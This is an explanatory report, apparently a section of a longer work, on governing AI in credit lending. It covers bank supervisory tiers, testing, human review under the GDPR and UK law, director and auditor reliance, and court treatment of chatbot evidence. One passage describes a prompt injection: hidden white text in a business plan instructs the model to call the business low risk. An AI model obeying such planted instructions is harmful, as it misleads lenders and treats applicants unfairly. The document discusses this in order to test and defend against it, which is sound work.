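Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering uses that a human controls and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 systems have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives two of the OCC's lending examples, with real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting, where the system helps staff assess an application, in Tier 2. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes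 that the method has no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

The baker's bank could use the same language model in ways that belong in different tiers. The bank might prefer to classify its memo system as internal drafting, which would be fair if the loan officer wrote his own assessment and used the software to tidy the prose. If he reads the memo to decide whether to lend, the system is helping with underwriting and looks like Tier 2. If an agent wrote the memo and sent the refusal before he had opened the file, the bank would be close to Tier 1.

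The explainability factor measures whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that would satisfy legal duties, such as American lenders' duty to tell refused applicants the main reasons. This is worth scoring, but a bank could easily score itself too high. Language models produce a rationale for almost anything, and those that Geng and colleagues tested identified the factors behind a credit score about as well as chance when they weren't given those factors. The memo should score well on this factor only if the bank can show that the memo's reasons came from the credit model or the file.

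The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It applies only to the national banks, federal savings associations and foreign banks' federal branches and agencies that the OCC supervises. Jones Day says examiners may still refer to it in upcoming examinations. A bank with a Tier 1 system would probably have a difficult examination if it could not answer questions like those in the table.

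### When a research tool begins to affect decisions

Systems can also move up the tiers without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the bank lets analysts use a language model to summarise news about different industries. A loan officer then pastes its summary on bakeries into the baker's file and gives "difficult conditions for independent bakeries" as a reason for refusing the loan. The software hasn't changed, but its output now affects who gets a loan.

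In a passage on permitted use that Mayer Brown quotes, the OCC suggests that a tool the bank has cleared only for research may need a new review before it interacts with customers or becomes "decision-relevant". It adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the output looks reasonable.

The second point matters even when the output is reasonable and has done no harm, because the original tests were for a different use. An analyst who reads ten sources on bakeries can cope with a summary that is wrong one time in 30, because the other nine will probably expose the mistake. The loan officer has one summary and no reason to doubt it. If the bank objects only when an output looks wrong, it will miss the errors that look right, which are the usual kind with a fluent model.

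It is harder to say when a tool becomes decision-relevant. An officer who has read a gloomy summary cannot forget it when he opens the baker's file, and a bank could hardly review everything its staff read. A workable rule might require fresh review once staff copy the tool's output into customer files or routinely consult it before deciding. The OCC suggests that banks state the limits in terms that someone can test. A bank can test "Officers may not paste its text into a credit file" by searching the files for that text, but it cannot test "For research only."

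### Testing the whole system

British supervisors did not exclude generative AI from their principles on model risk, so firms have been trying to apply those principles to it. At the Bank of England's roundtables, some participants wanted more testing and guardrails and less reliance on tracing inputs to outputs. They also said the usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. The Bank published a summary of these views but did not endorse them.

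The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) summarise a workshop on explainability in generative AI, which was discussed at the consortium's June meeting. The consortium brings together industry members, the Bank and the FCA. Workshop members wanted firms to manage risk for the whole system, because most uses combine several models and components that can change independently. They favoured testing each part as well as the system from end to end. Members of another workshop counted prompts and retrieved documents among the parts.

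To follow this advice, the baker's bank could run 400 old applications through every step, from fetching the accounts to finishing the memo. Reviewers would compare the memos with the files and the scores. This would catch correct scores that are misreported in the memo, which separate reviews can miss. The bank would still need to test each part, since a bad memo alone would not be enough to identify which step went wrong. Even if each part tests well, errors can add up across steps. If an agent takes five steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time.

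Limits matter most for agents, because an agent can do harm before anyone reads its output. The bank could let its agent open only the current applicant's records, process no more than 50 files an hour, and draft letters but not send them. The OCC's framework points to similar controls, including narrow permissions, caps on the rate of activity, and switches that stop an agent. National Law Review notes the OCC's point that a system can run normally in a technical sense while taking inappropriate actions, so a bank that monitors only outages would not notice those actions.

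The workshop on explainability also defined its subject by outcomes, as understanding how decisions are made and whether the system behaves as intended, which is looser than the usual meaning. A memo system could behave as intended on 400 files without anyone being able to say why it called the baker's turnover volatile. Firms can argue that behaving as intended is enough for some uses, but they should not call it an explanation, especially when dealing with the baker.

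Consortium members also complained that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under the British principles regardless of its use, which makes it hard to keep controls proportionate. They suggested counting safeguards in a system's favour, and one member questioned whether complexity alone should decide the classification. They would get much of what they want under the American tiers.

### Rare and new failures

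Outcome tests are poor at catching failures that are rare or that nobody has thought of. Suppose the memo system mixes up two customers' records once in every 2,000 files. A test on 500 files has a 78% chance of missing the problem. If the bank then writes 40,000 memos a year, about 20 people will have someone else's debts in their file. A larger test would be more likely to catch this error, but it wouldn't help with a new kind of failure. For example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in a business plan telling the language model to describe the business as low risk. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to pass off instructions as data, and a test on old applications would miss it if none of them contained one.

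Supporters of outcome testing can reply that a test need not be a random sample. Testers can plant mixed-up records and hidden instructions, and the OCC's framework includes such adversarial tests. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework also suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. The bank could use a second language model to compare all 40,000 memos with their files, which would be too much work for any team of people. The second model may miss the same errors as the first, so people would have to check a sample of its results, including memos it passed.

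Limits also work against failures nobody predicted. If the agent cannot send letters, no prompt injection can make it send one. The consortium's workshop on unusual cases added a plan for handling failures: identify the type of failure, detect its signs in practice, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance.

This reply is convincing for actions and less so for text. Software can block a payment above 500 or a letter without a signature, but nobody can list in advance every sentence that would mislead a loan officer. The reply also depends on each bank being able to see its own failures. Consortium members warned that similar errors could build up slowly across firms and show up only when someone compares firms. If several lenders rent the same language model and it tends to describe seasonal businesses as unstable, each lender will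 see only a few cautious memos, which won't look unusual.

Still, the objection is a weak argument for returning to the older method. Nobody can inspect a large language model closely enough to identify the one file in 2,000 where it will confuse two customers. A bank that cannot accept the remaining risk can assign the system fewer tasks.

### Three uses of the same memo

The bank can also do some of the tracing that firms at the roundtables had given up. It can often trace a sentence in the memo to a page in the baker's file, even though it cannot follow the language model's calculations. How useful this is depends on what the bank wants to use the memo for.

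| Use | What the memo offers | What the bank has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the file contains | Every statement matches a document, nothing important is missing, and no other customer's data appear |
| Analysis | What the facts mean | All of the above, and also that comparisons are sound, claims about the score survive a rerun of the credit model, and conclusions depend on the relevant facts |
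| Recommendation | What the bank should do | All of the above, and also that the same file gets the same advice, the advice improves on the score, similar applicants get similar treatment, and the reasons would satisfy the law |

A summary is the easiest to test because the answers are in the file. The software can link each statement to its source so a reviewer can check it in seconds. Three hundred summaries without a factual error would suggest an error rate below about 1%. Testing for omissions takes more work. The bank could plant a fact in 100 test files, such as a shop lease that expires in eight months, and count how many summaries mention it.

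"Turnover is too volatile" is analysis, because no document in the file contains that judgment. The bank should ask what the baker's turnover is being compared with. If her monthly sales typically vary by 20% and those of similar bakeries vary by 25%, the sentence is misleading even if every figure behind it is correct. The bank also has to find out whether the sentence depended on her accounts. A tester can replace them with steadier ones and generate the memo again, several times for each version because the output varies. If the phrase appears in seven runs out of ten with the real accounts and six out of ten with the steadier ones, there is little sign that the accounts mattered. The tester should also change details that ought to make no difference, such as the baker's first name or the order of the documents.

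A recommendation needs all of this and some evidence that following it leads to better loans. Evidence on defaults is slow to arrive and incomplete, and the language models that AlMarri and colleagues tested predicted defaults worse than ordinary boosted trees. The memo's language model also sees the 6.2% and the 5% limit, so it can recommend refusal without using anything else in the file. If it agrees with the score on 990 of 1,000 past applications, an officer who sees a high score and a memo recommending refusal may think he has two opinions when he has one. The bank could withhold the score from the model and check whether its recommendations still separate good borrowers from bad ones. It could also look at the ten applications where the two disagreed, though ten cases are too few to show much.

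The baker's memo gives volatile turnover as a reason to refuse her, so it is at least analysis, and a loan officer in a hurry will probably treat it as a recommendation. If the bank tested the system only on summaries, it has no evidence that the system is reliable for analysis or recommendations. The bank could run the missing tests, or it could take the cheaper option of changing the prompt so that the memo reports her monthly sales and leaves the officer to decide whether they are volatile.

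## When does a human sign-off make the decision a human one?

A loan officer signed the refusal of the baker's loan application, so the bank will probably call the decision his. Under data protection law, it may still count as automated, depending on what he did before he signed. If he only confirmed the model's score, the baker may have the extra rights that come with automated decisions, and in the EU the bank may have needed a legal exception to decide this way.

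The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

### When the score is already the decision

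In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, rejected the argument that companies that produce scores only supply information and somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights on the grounds that they were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

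The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though a bank still had to issue the refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it lacked the information.

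Article 22 works as a prohibition, so it applies even if an applicant does not object. A company can still make a decision it covers if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

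The ruling's implications are less clear for a bank that runs its own model, as the baker's bank may. In that case, no information gets lost between two companies. But if the bank's officers refuse almost everyone above the 5% limit, it would struggle to show that the officers make the decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. A bank that often lends to people with poor scores might therefore get a different answer.

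EU governments want to amend the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament cannot start until MEPs agree their position, so the changes are not yet law.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law, and the new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person and includes credit scoring. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

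A British bank can generally make solely automated decisions, with tighter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So the officer's involvement mostly determines whether the baker gets these safeguards, not whether the bank may use its model. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) similarly treats human review both as something that helps to settle whether a decision is solely automated and as a compliance task. Banks have an awkward incentive to call their officers' reviews meaningful, because they then have fewer duties to the applicant under these provisions.

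The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has tried to say what meaningful involvement requires. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
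- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

Human review has to happen in every case and before the bank applies the decision, so spot checks are not enough. The bank should also record what the reviewer did.

The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule set by a person, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. The baker's bank probably could not successfully argue that its software only applied the 5% limit set by its credit committee, because the software also had to evaluate the baker to produce the 6.2%.

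Some organisations seem not to know whether their decisions count as human or solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and, according to Chambers, found that many were probably making solely automated decisions. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

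### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes most AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The oversight measures must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review.

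It is hard to verify that a reviewer is aware of automation bias. A bank can prove that its loan officer attended a course on the bias, but it can't easily prove that he resisted it in a particular file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, so it is not enough for a reviewer to check whether the system is as accurate as its maker promised. If nobody knows what the fair outcome would have been, it is hard to show that the system led the reviewer away from it.

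The Act also requires the companies that provide the systems to enable this awareness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the officer's screen, but the bank decides how many files he has to finish in a day.

### What the officer would need

American examiners now have similar questions to consider. According to National Law Review, the OCC's November 2026 framework distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system operates by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third, with a human over the loop who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

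The loan officer who signs each refusal is in the loop. If an AI agent sent the refusals while he watched a list of them on a screen, he would be on the loop. Under the ICO's draft, the refusals he did not review in time would then be solely automated. The credit committee that reads a monthly report is over the loop.

The OCC warns that an approval that is little more than clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. It expects a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does. These conditions are quite demanding for the baker's bank.

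The most important factor is probably whether the officer has information the model lacks. If he has only the application, the score and a memo written from both, he has little basis for correcting the model. He is unlikely to be better than the model's several hundred decision trees at telling a 6.2% risk from a 4.8% risk using the same figures. But he could phone the applicant and learn that the late payments on her record belong to someone else.

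The officer also needs enough time for each file. With 60 files in a seven-hour day, he has seven minutes for each, and one long conversation takes up the time for several. Competence includes knowing which facts the model did not see, so that he looks for those instead of counting the borrower's debt again, which the model has already counted.

A loan officer's authority to overrule the model has to be usable as well as written down. If he must write a page to overrule it but can agree with one click, he will soon learn to agree. The same will happen if his manager reviews every loan that defaults after he overruled a refusal, but never reviews a refusal that was wrong. His signature will then make him the moral crumple zone described earlier. The bank could require a short reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and judge him on whether his reasons were sensible at the time, even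 if some of the loans fail.

### Do reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

The most relevant experiment tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, about half of them from banking. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

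The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending part, each received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return. The researchers trained models to predict who would return the most. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, which the "fair" one left out. The bankers then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned money according to what one of their chosen applicants had repaid. Some had no AI, some had the fair model's grades and some had the generic model's. Those with AI saw how each characteristic affected the grade, and the researchers told them whether the model might lead them to discriminate. The personnel staff similarly chose whom to hire for a test of adding numbers.

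The professionals mostly didn't defer to the AI. When it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which discriminated in favour of men. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair model and became discrimination against women with the generic one. A weak influence on each choice can shift the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

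The stakes were only a few euros, and participants questioned how realistic the task was. The researchers also kept no separate data for a final test of the models, so the models may have looked better than they were. Still, the result is useful evidence that people do not always obey a computer. Gaudeul and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice.

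Other experiments found much heavier reliance on AI advice, as Norton (2026) reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. The European professionals could use interview scores, incomes and their own firm preferences, which may explain much of the difference.

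Reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. It also cites research on dermatologists who became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. A bank that tests its officers in the first month may learn little about how they will behave after a year.

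A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If this applies to lending, a bank that installs a model because it outperforms the loan officers should not assume that those officers will improve the model's judgments.

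### Twenty overrides

Banks often count overrides, the cases in which a reviewer rejects the model's recommendation, because the count is easy to get. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 20. If five of those 20 were wrong and 15 were right, she corrects five errors and adds 15. Forty-five of the original errors remain, the total rises from 50 to 60, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94%.

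A quarter of the recommendations the reviewer overrode were wrong, compared with one in 20 overall, so she is five times better than chance at finding errors. Her overrides still reduce accuracy, because more than half of them would have to be right to improve it.

| Reviewer's overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |
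| 20, of which 5 are right | 5 | 15 | 60 | 94.0% |
| 20, of which 10 are right | 10 | 10 | 50 | 95.0% |
| 20, of which 18 are right | 18 | 2 | 34 | 96.6% |

The last three reviewers all have an override rate of 2%, so an examiner who saw only that rate could not tell the helpful one from the harmful one. A rate of zero would be suspicious, but it might mean that the model was very good or that the reviewer had nothing to add.

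Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but a bank may consider some errors worse than others. Suppose the model recommended approving all 20 loans and the reviewer refused them. Suppose also that five would have defaulted, costing the bank 30,000 each, and the other 15 would have earned it 3,000 each. Her refusals saved the bank 150,000 in losses and gave up 45,000 in earnings, so it is 105,000 better off, but 15 people who would have repaid do not get their loans. The bank should therefore decide which errors it wants its reviewers to catch before it measures how well they do.

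### Finding out whether the reviewer helps

In practice, nobody at the bank knows which 50 recommendations are wrong, but a tester could estimate how often officers catch errors by planting some. The tester could put 40 altered files into the officers' normal work, some with another customer's payments in them and some with a misread turnover figure, and remove them before any letter goes out. If the officers catch four, the detection rate is 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 24%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that most such errors get through. The planted files have to be rare, since officers who expect an error in every tenth file will look harder than they normally do.

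To measure how much the score influences its officers, the bank could give the files of 200 applicants above the limit to other officers, without the score or the memo. If the first officers refused 196 and the second group refused 120, the model's output probably made a large difference. Ordinary disagreement between officers would tend to go in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 76. The gap is directly relevant to whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, though it doesn't show which group was right.

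The bank can also check how the overrides turned out, at least where an officer approved a loan and the bank can see whether the borrower repaid. Even with complete results, 20 overrides are too few to measure the reviewer's success rate precisely. If five are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

Overrides need checking for bias as well as accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals used their freedom partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred, and recommended reviewing such decisions. If officers make exceptions for 12 in 100 men above the limit but 4 in 100 women above it, the bank has a problem that testing the model alone would not reveal.

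### Blame or protection?

A cynic would say that banks want the signature more than the review, because a signature gives them someone to blame and may exempt the decision from the rules on automated decisions. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Only 13 people were interviewed, all volunteers, but their attitude would make them poor protection against a faulty model that their employer had approved.

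Others see human review as necessary protection for people whose circumstances the model was not built for. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also thought they could judge an individual's situation better than a machine. The experiment could not properly test that belief, because the researchers limited the models to the characteristics that the professionals also saw. It shows that people added little when they had no extra information, whereas a loan officer who has just spoken to the baker would have some.

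The evidence therefore gives little support for having an officer glance at every file, but there is still a good case for careful review where the officer can find something out. Suppose the bank has 250 hours of officers' time a month for 1,000 applicants above the limit. It can give each file 15 minutes, or it can give 75 minutes to each of 200 files and accept that the other 800 decisions are automated. The 200 would be files with disputed records, unusual businesses or facts outside the model's training data. The second arrangement would probably catch more mistakes, though the bank should test that with planted errors. In the EU, the bank would also need one of Article 22's exceptions for the 800 automated decisions.

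The baker would be among the 200 if her turnover was lower than any in the training data. If she were among the 800, a person would look at her case only if she asked, so the refusal letter would have to tell her that she could ask.

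## When may a board, an auditor or a court rely on a model's output?

The directors of the baker's bank use its models' forecasts to decide how much to lend, and its auditor checks the accounts that use those forecasts. If the baker sues, a judge may have to decide whether the 6.2% figure can count as evidence. The rules for directors, auditors and courts are mostly older than machine learning, and they differ on who has to justify a figure.

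### What protects a director

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors may also rely on any other person if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

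Delaware law does not require directors to investigate the report themselves. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) contrasts this with Australian law, which requires an independent inquiry. But the Delaware Supreme Court set a limit in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), holding that a board is entitled to "good faith, not blind reliance". The directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. He had based the price on what a buyer could afford to borrow and repay, without studying what the company was worth. The directors didn't find out how he had reached it. The court held that his talk was not a report they could rely on, partly because he was poorly informed about the deal.

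A director who accepts a chatbot's valuation without asking where it came from would be in a similar position, and would face the added difficulty that the statute protects reliance on a person. Software is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and it is hard to see how it could have "professional or expert competence" in the statute's sense. A separate clause on dividends, which FindLaw reproduces, also refers to "any other person". JD Supra raises the same question about California's statute, which covers only reports from specified persons.

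A director who relied on a model's output could argue that it is among the company's records. That might work for a list of last month's missed payments, but it seems hard to defend for a prediction. The director could also argue that the board chose the vendor carefully, and that the vendor is a company, which the law usually treats as a person. But the vendor has at most said that its product is good, and has given no opinion on whether the bank should lend more to bakers.

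The directors' best argument for relying on a model's output is that an officer presented it. If the chief risk officer has tested a forecast and vouches for it to the board, the directors are relying on her report, which the statute clearly covers. This argument works only if she knows more than the software told her. If she has merely pasted its answer into a slide, she is in much the same position as Van Gorkom.

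Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to their attention, and must not ignore its warnings. Boards increasingly use AI for some of this monitoring. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors need not understand a model's internal mechanics, but must try in good faith to design, validate and supervise the system with its opacity in mind. This reading is sensible but untested. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

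The charters of most large Delaware companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who seeks damages from a director generally has to show disloyalty or bad faith.

### What boards and investors have used AI for

In the most fully documented case, a chief executive took a chatbot's advice. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. Sales forecasts then suggested that Krafton would have to pay. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton's chief executive feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and consulted a chatbot to devise a "takeover" strategy.

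Stites & Harbison's *Buyer's Use of AI Backfires* quotes part of the resulting strategy, which combined hardball by the legal and finance teams with softer offers of support and incentives. Krafton locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and dismissed the studio's two founders and its chief executive. The court found that Krafton had broken the contract, reinstated the chief executive and extended the period for earning the extra payment.

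The case does not settle when a director may rely on AI, because the claim was against the company for breach of contract. But it does show that an executive's conversations with a chatbot can be disclosed. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that such conversations may not be privileged (protected from disclosure as confidential legal advice) if no lawyer was involved.

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using outside advisers to help it vote at American companies' shareholder meetings and replaced them with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ. The platform collects data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. The managers still formally decide, but with that many meetings they are unlikely to look closely at every routine vote.

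In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would be a voting member of its board. A Delaware corporation could not do this, because its directors must be natural persons.

### What the minutes should record

Suppose a bank's chief risk officer asks the board to raise small-business lending from 800 million to 1.2 billion, because a model predicts that the bank will lose only 2% of the new loans. If the minutes read "considered AI analysis and approved the increase", nobody can tell later whether the directors relied on her or on the model.

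Better minutes would name her as the presenter and give the model's version. They would record that validators had found the model too optimistic about firms less than two years old, that a director asked what would happen in a recession, and that she estimated losses of 5%. They would also give the board's reasons for going ahead and any conditions, such as a cap on loans to new firms. The slides and test results should be stored with the minutes.

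Shareholders can demand many of these records before they sue. Akerman describes the board record as both the plaintiff's main means of attack and the company's main defense. If the directors enforced the cap, the minutes of the lending decision would protect them. If they let it lapse and new firms defaulted in large numbers, the same minutes would prove that they had known of the weakness. Some lawyers might therefore prefer shorter minutes, but a board needs some proof that it relied on an officer if it wants protection for doing so.

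### When an output is audit evidence

An auditor may have to deal with two models, one that the bank used to prepare its accounts and one that the auditor uses to check them.

The bank's model estimates how much the bank should set aside for loans that will go bad. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, requires auditors to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. For an estimate like this, its standards let the auditor test the bank's process, develop an independent estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts.

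The last two methods can work even if nobody can explain the model. If the bank has set aside 40 million and the auditor's simpler calculation gives a range of 37 to 45 million, the range gives some support to the bank's figure. The auditor still has to check the underlying records, in case both figures depend on the same false payment histories. Later events help less with loans than with, say, a disputed invoice that a customer pays in January, because most borrowers who will default have not yet done so when the auditor signs.

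The auditor might run her own model on all two million entries in the bank's ledger and have it flag 300 as unusual. The PCAOB has amended its standards to cover such technology-assisted analysis, for audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments apply to data analysis whether or not it uses AI. If an auditor uses the analysis to pick items for investigation, she must decide whether those items point to misstatements or weak controls. If she uses one procedure for two purposes, it must achieve both.

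That second requirement matters because a list of 300 unusual entries helps an auditor decide where to look, but does not show that the other 1,999,700 are correct. To use the tool as evidence about those, she has to know how much it misses. She could test this by adding 60 false entries to a copy of the ledger and counting how many the tool flags.

An auditor's working papers must show who did the work and who reviewed it, and must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. American firms must keep these papers for seven years, by which time the vendor of a language model will probably have withdrawn it. If the auditor used a model to search 500 loan contracts for unusual repayment terms, an inspector may be unable to rerun the search. The file should therefore include the contracts, her instructions,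 the output and the sample of contracts she read herself. The inspector can then repeat her reading of the sample to check whether the search worked.

In Britain the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025. The guidance covers documentation and includes a worked example of a hypothetical tool that helps choose which accounting entries to test. An accompanying review of how the six largest audit firms approve their automated tools found that the firms did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms that monitored the tools mostly tracked how much staff used them.

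This finding is awkward for a profession that asks its clients for evidence. In the firms' defence, audit quality is hard to measure, since a misstatement the auditor missed may never come to light. But an audit firm could test it by planting errors, at least as easily as a bank could test its loan officers that way.

### The expert who could not say what he had asked

*Matter of Weber* (2024) began as a family dispute over a holiday property in the Bahamas. The Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, which handles wills and estates, heard the case. Michael Weber died in 2003 and left assets in trust for his son Owen, with Michael's sister Susan as trustee. The trust acquired the property, on Cat Island, and sold it in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that Susan should have sold it years earlier and invested the money, and that she had kept it partly for her own holidays.

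His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust had lost. He assumed that a sale in 2004 would have brought in $250,000, and estimated what that sum would have earned in a Vanguard fund. He then used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his figures. When questioned, he could not remember what he had asked it, say what sources it had used or explain how it reached its answers.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot himself for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021. He got $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The three answers were within about 0.3% of one another, and Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but he thought any variation called the tool's reliability into question.

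He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. The reply was that experts should check its work, which he took as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because a chatbot could produce that reply whether or not its arithmetic was right.

Ranson insisted that people who advise on trusts generally accept the use of such tools, but he could not name a publication to support this. That mattered because New York admits scientific evidence only if the relevant field generally accepts the method, a test known as *Frye* after a 1923 case. The judge compared Copilot with software for analysing DNA that New York's highest court had accepted in 2022. In that case, experts had explained the mathematics at a full hearing, and scientific journals had published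 peer-reviewed articles on the method.

The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. The ruling has limited authority because it comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and because the outcome did not depend on the chatbot. The judge had already found that Susan Weber had not breached her duty, and he had rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons. Ranson had started his calculation from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property, and had left the actual sale proceeds out of his revised version. He had also skipped what he called the industry's standard analysis because it cost too much.

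Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* argues that the court needed no special rule for AI, because an expert who uses a spreadsheet also has to show his work. That seems right about Ranson. With a page of fund returns and a few lines of arithmetic, the other side could have checked his figure without understanding Copilot. A special rule is more useful when an expert has no such data and arithmetic to show.

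Courts are still working out how much of an expert's use of AI the other side may see. In a federal case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered an expert to hand over her prompts because she had used AI to narrow down the documents she worked from, which made the prompts part of her method. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the order is on hold while a more senior judge considers it.

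The same article describes an engineer hired by the manufacturer 3M as an expert after a fatal explosion in Houston. During his deposition, or pre-trial questioning, he produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M. It might well have reached the same verdict without the chat history, but an expert who asks a model for a particular conclusion and then signs it will find it hard to show that he reached it himself.

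### Proposed Rule 707

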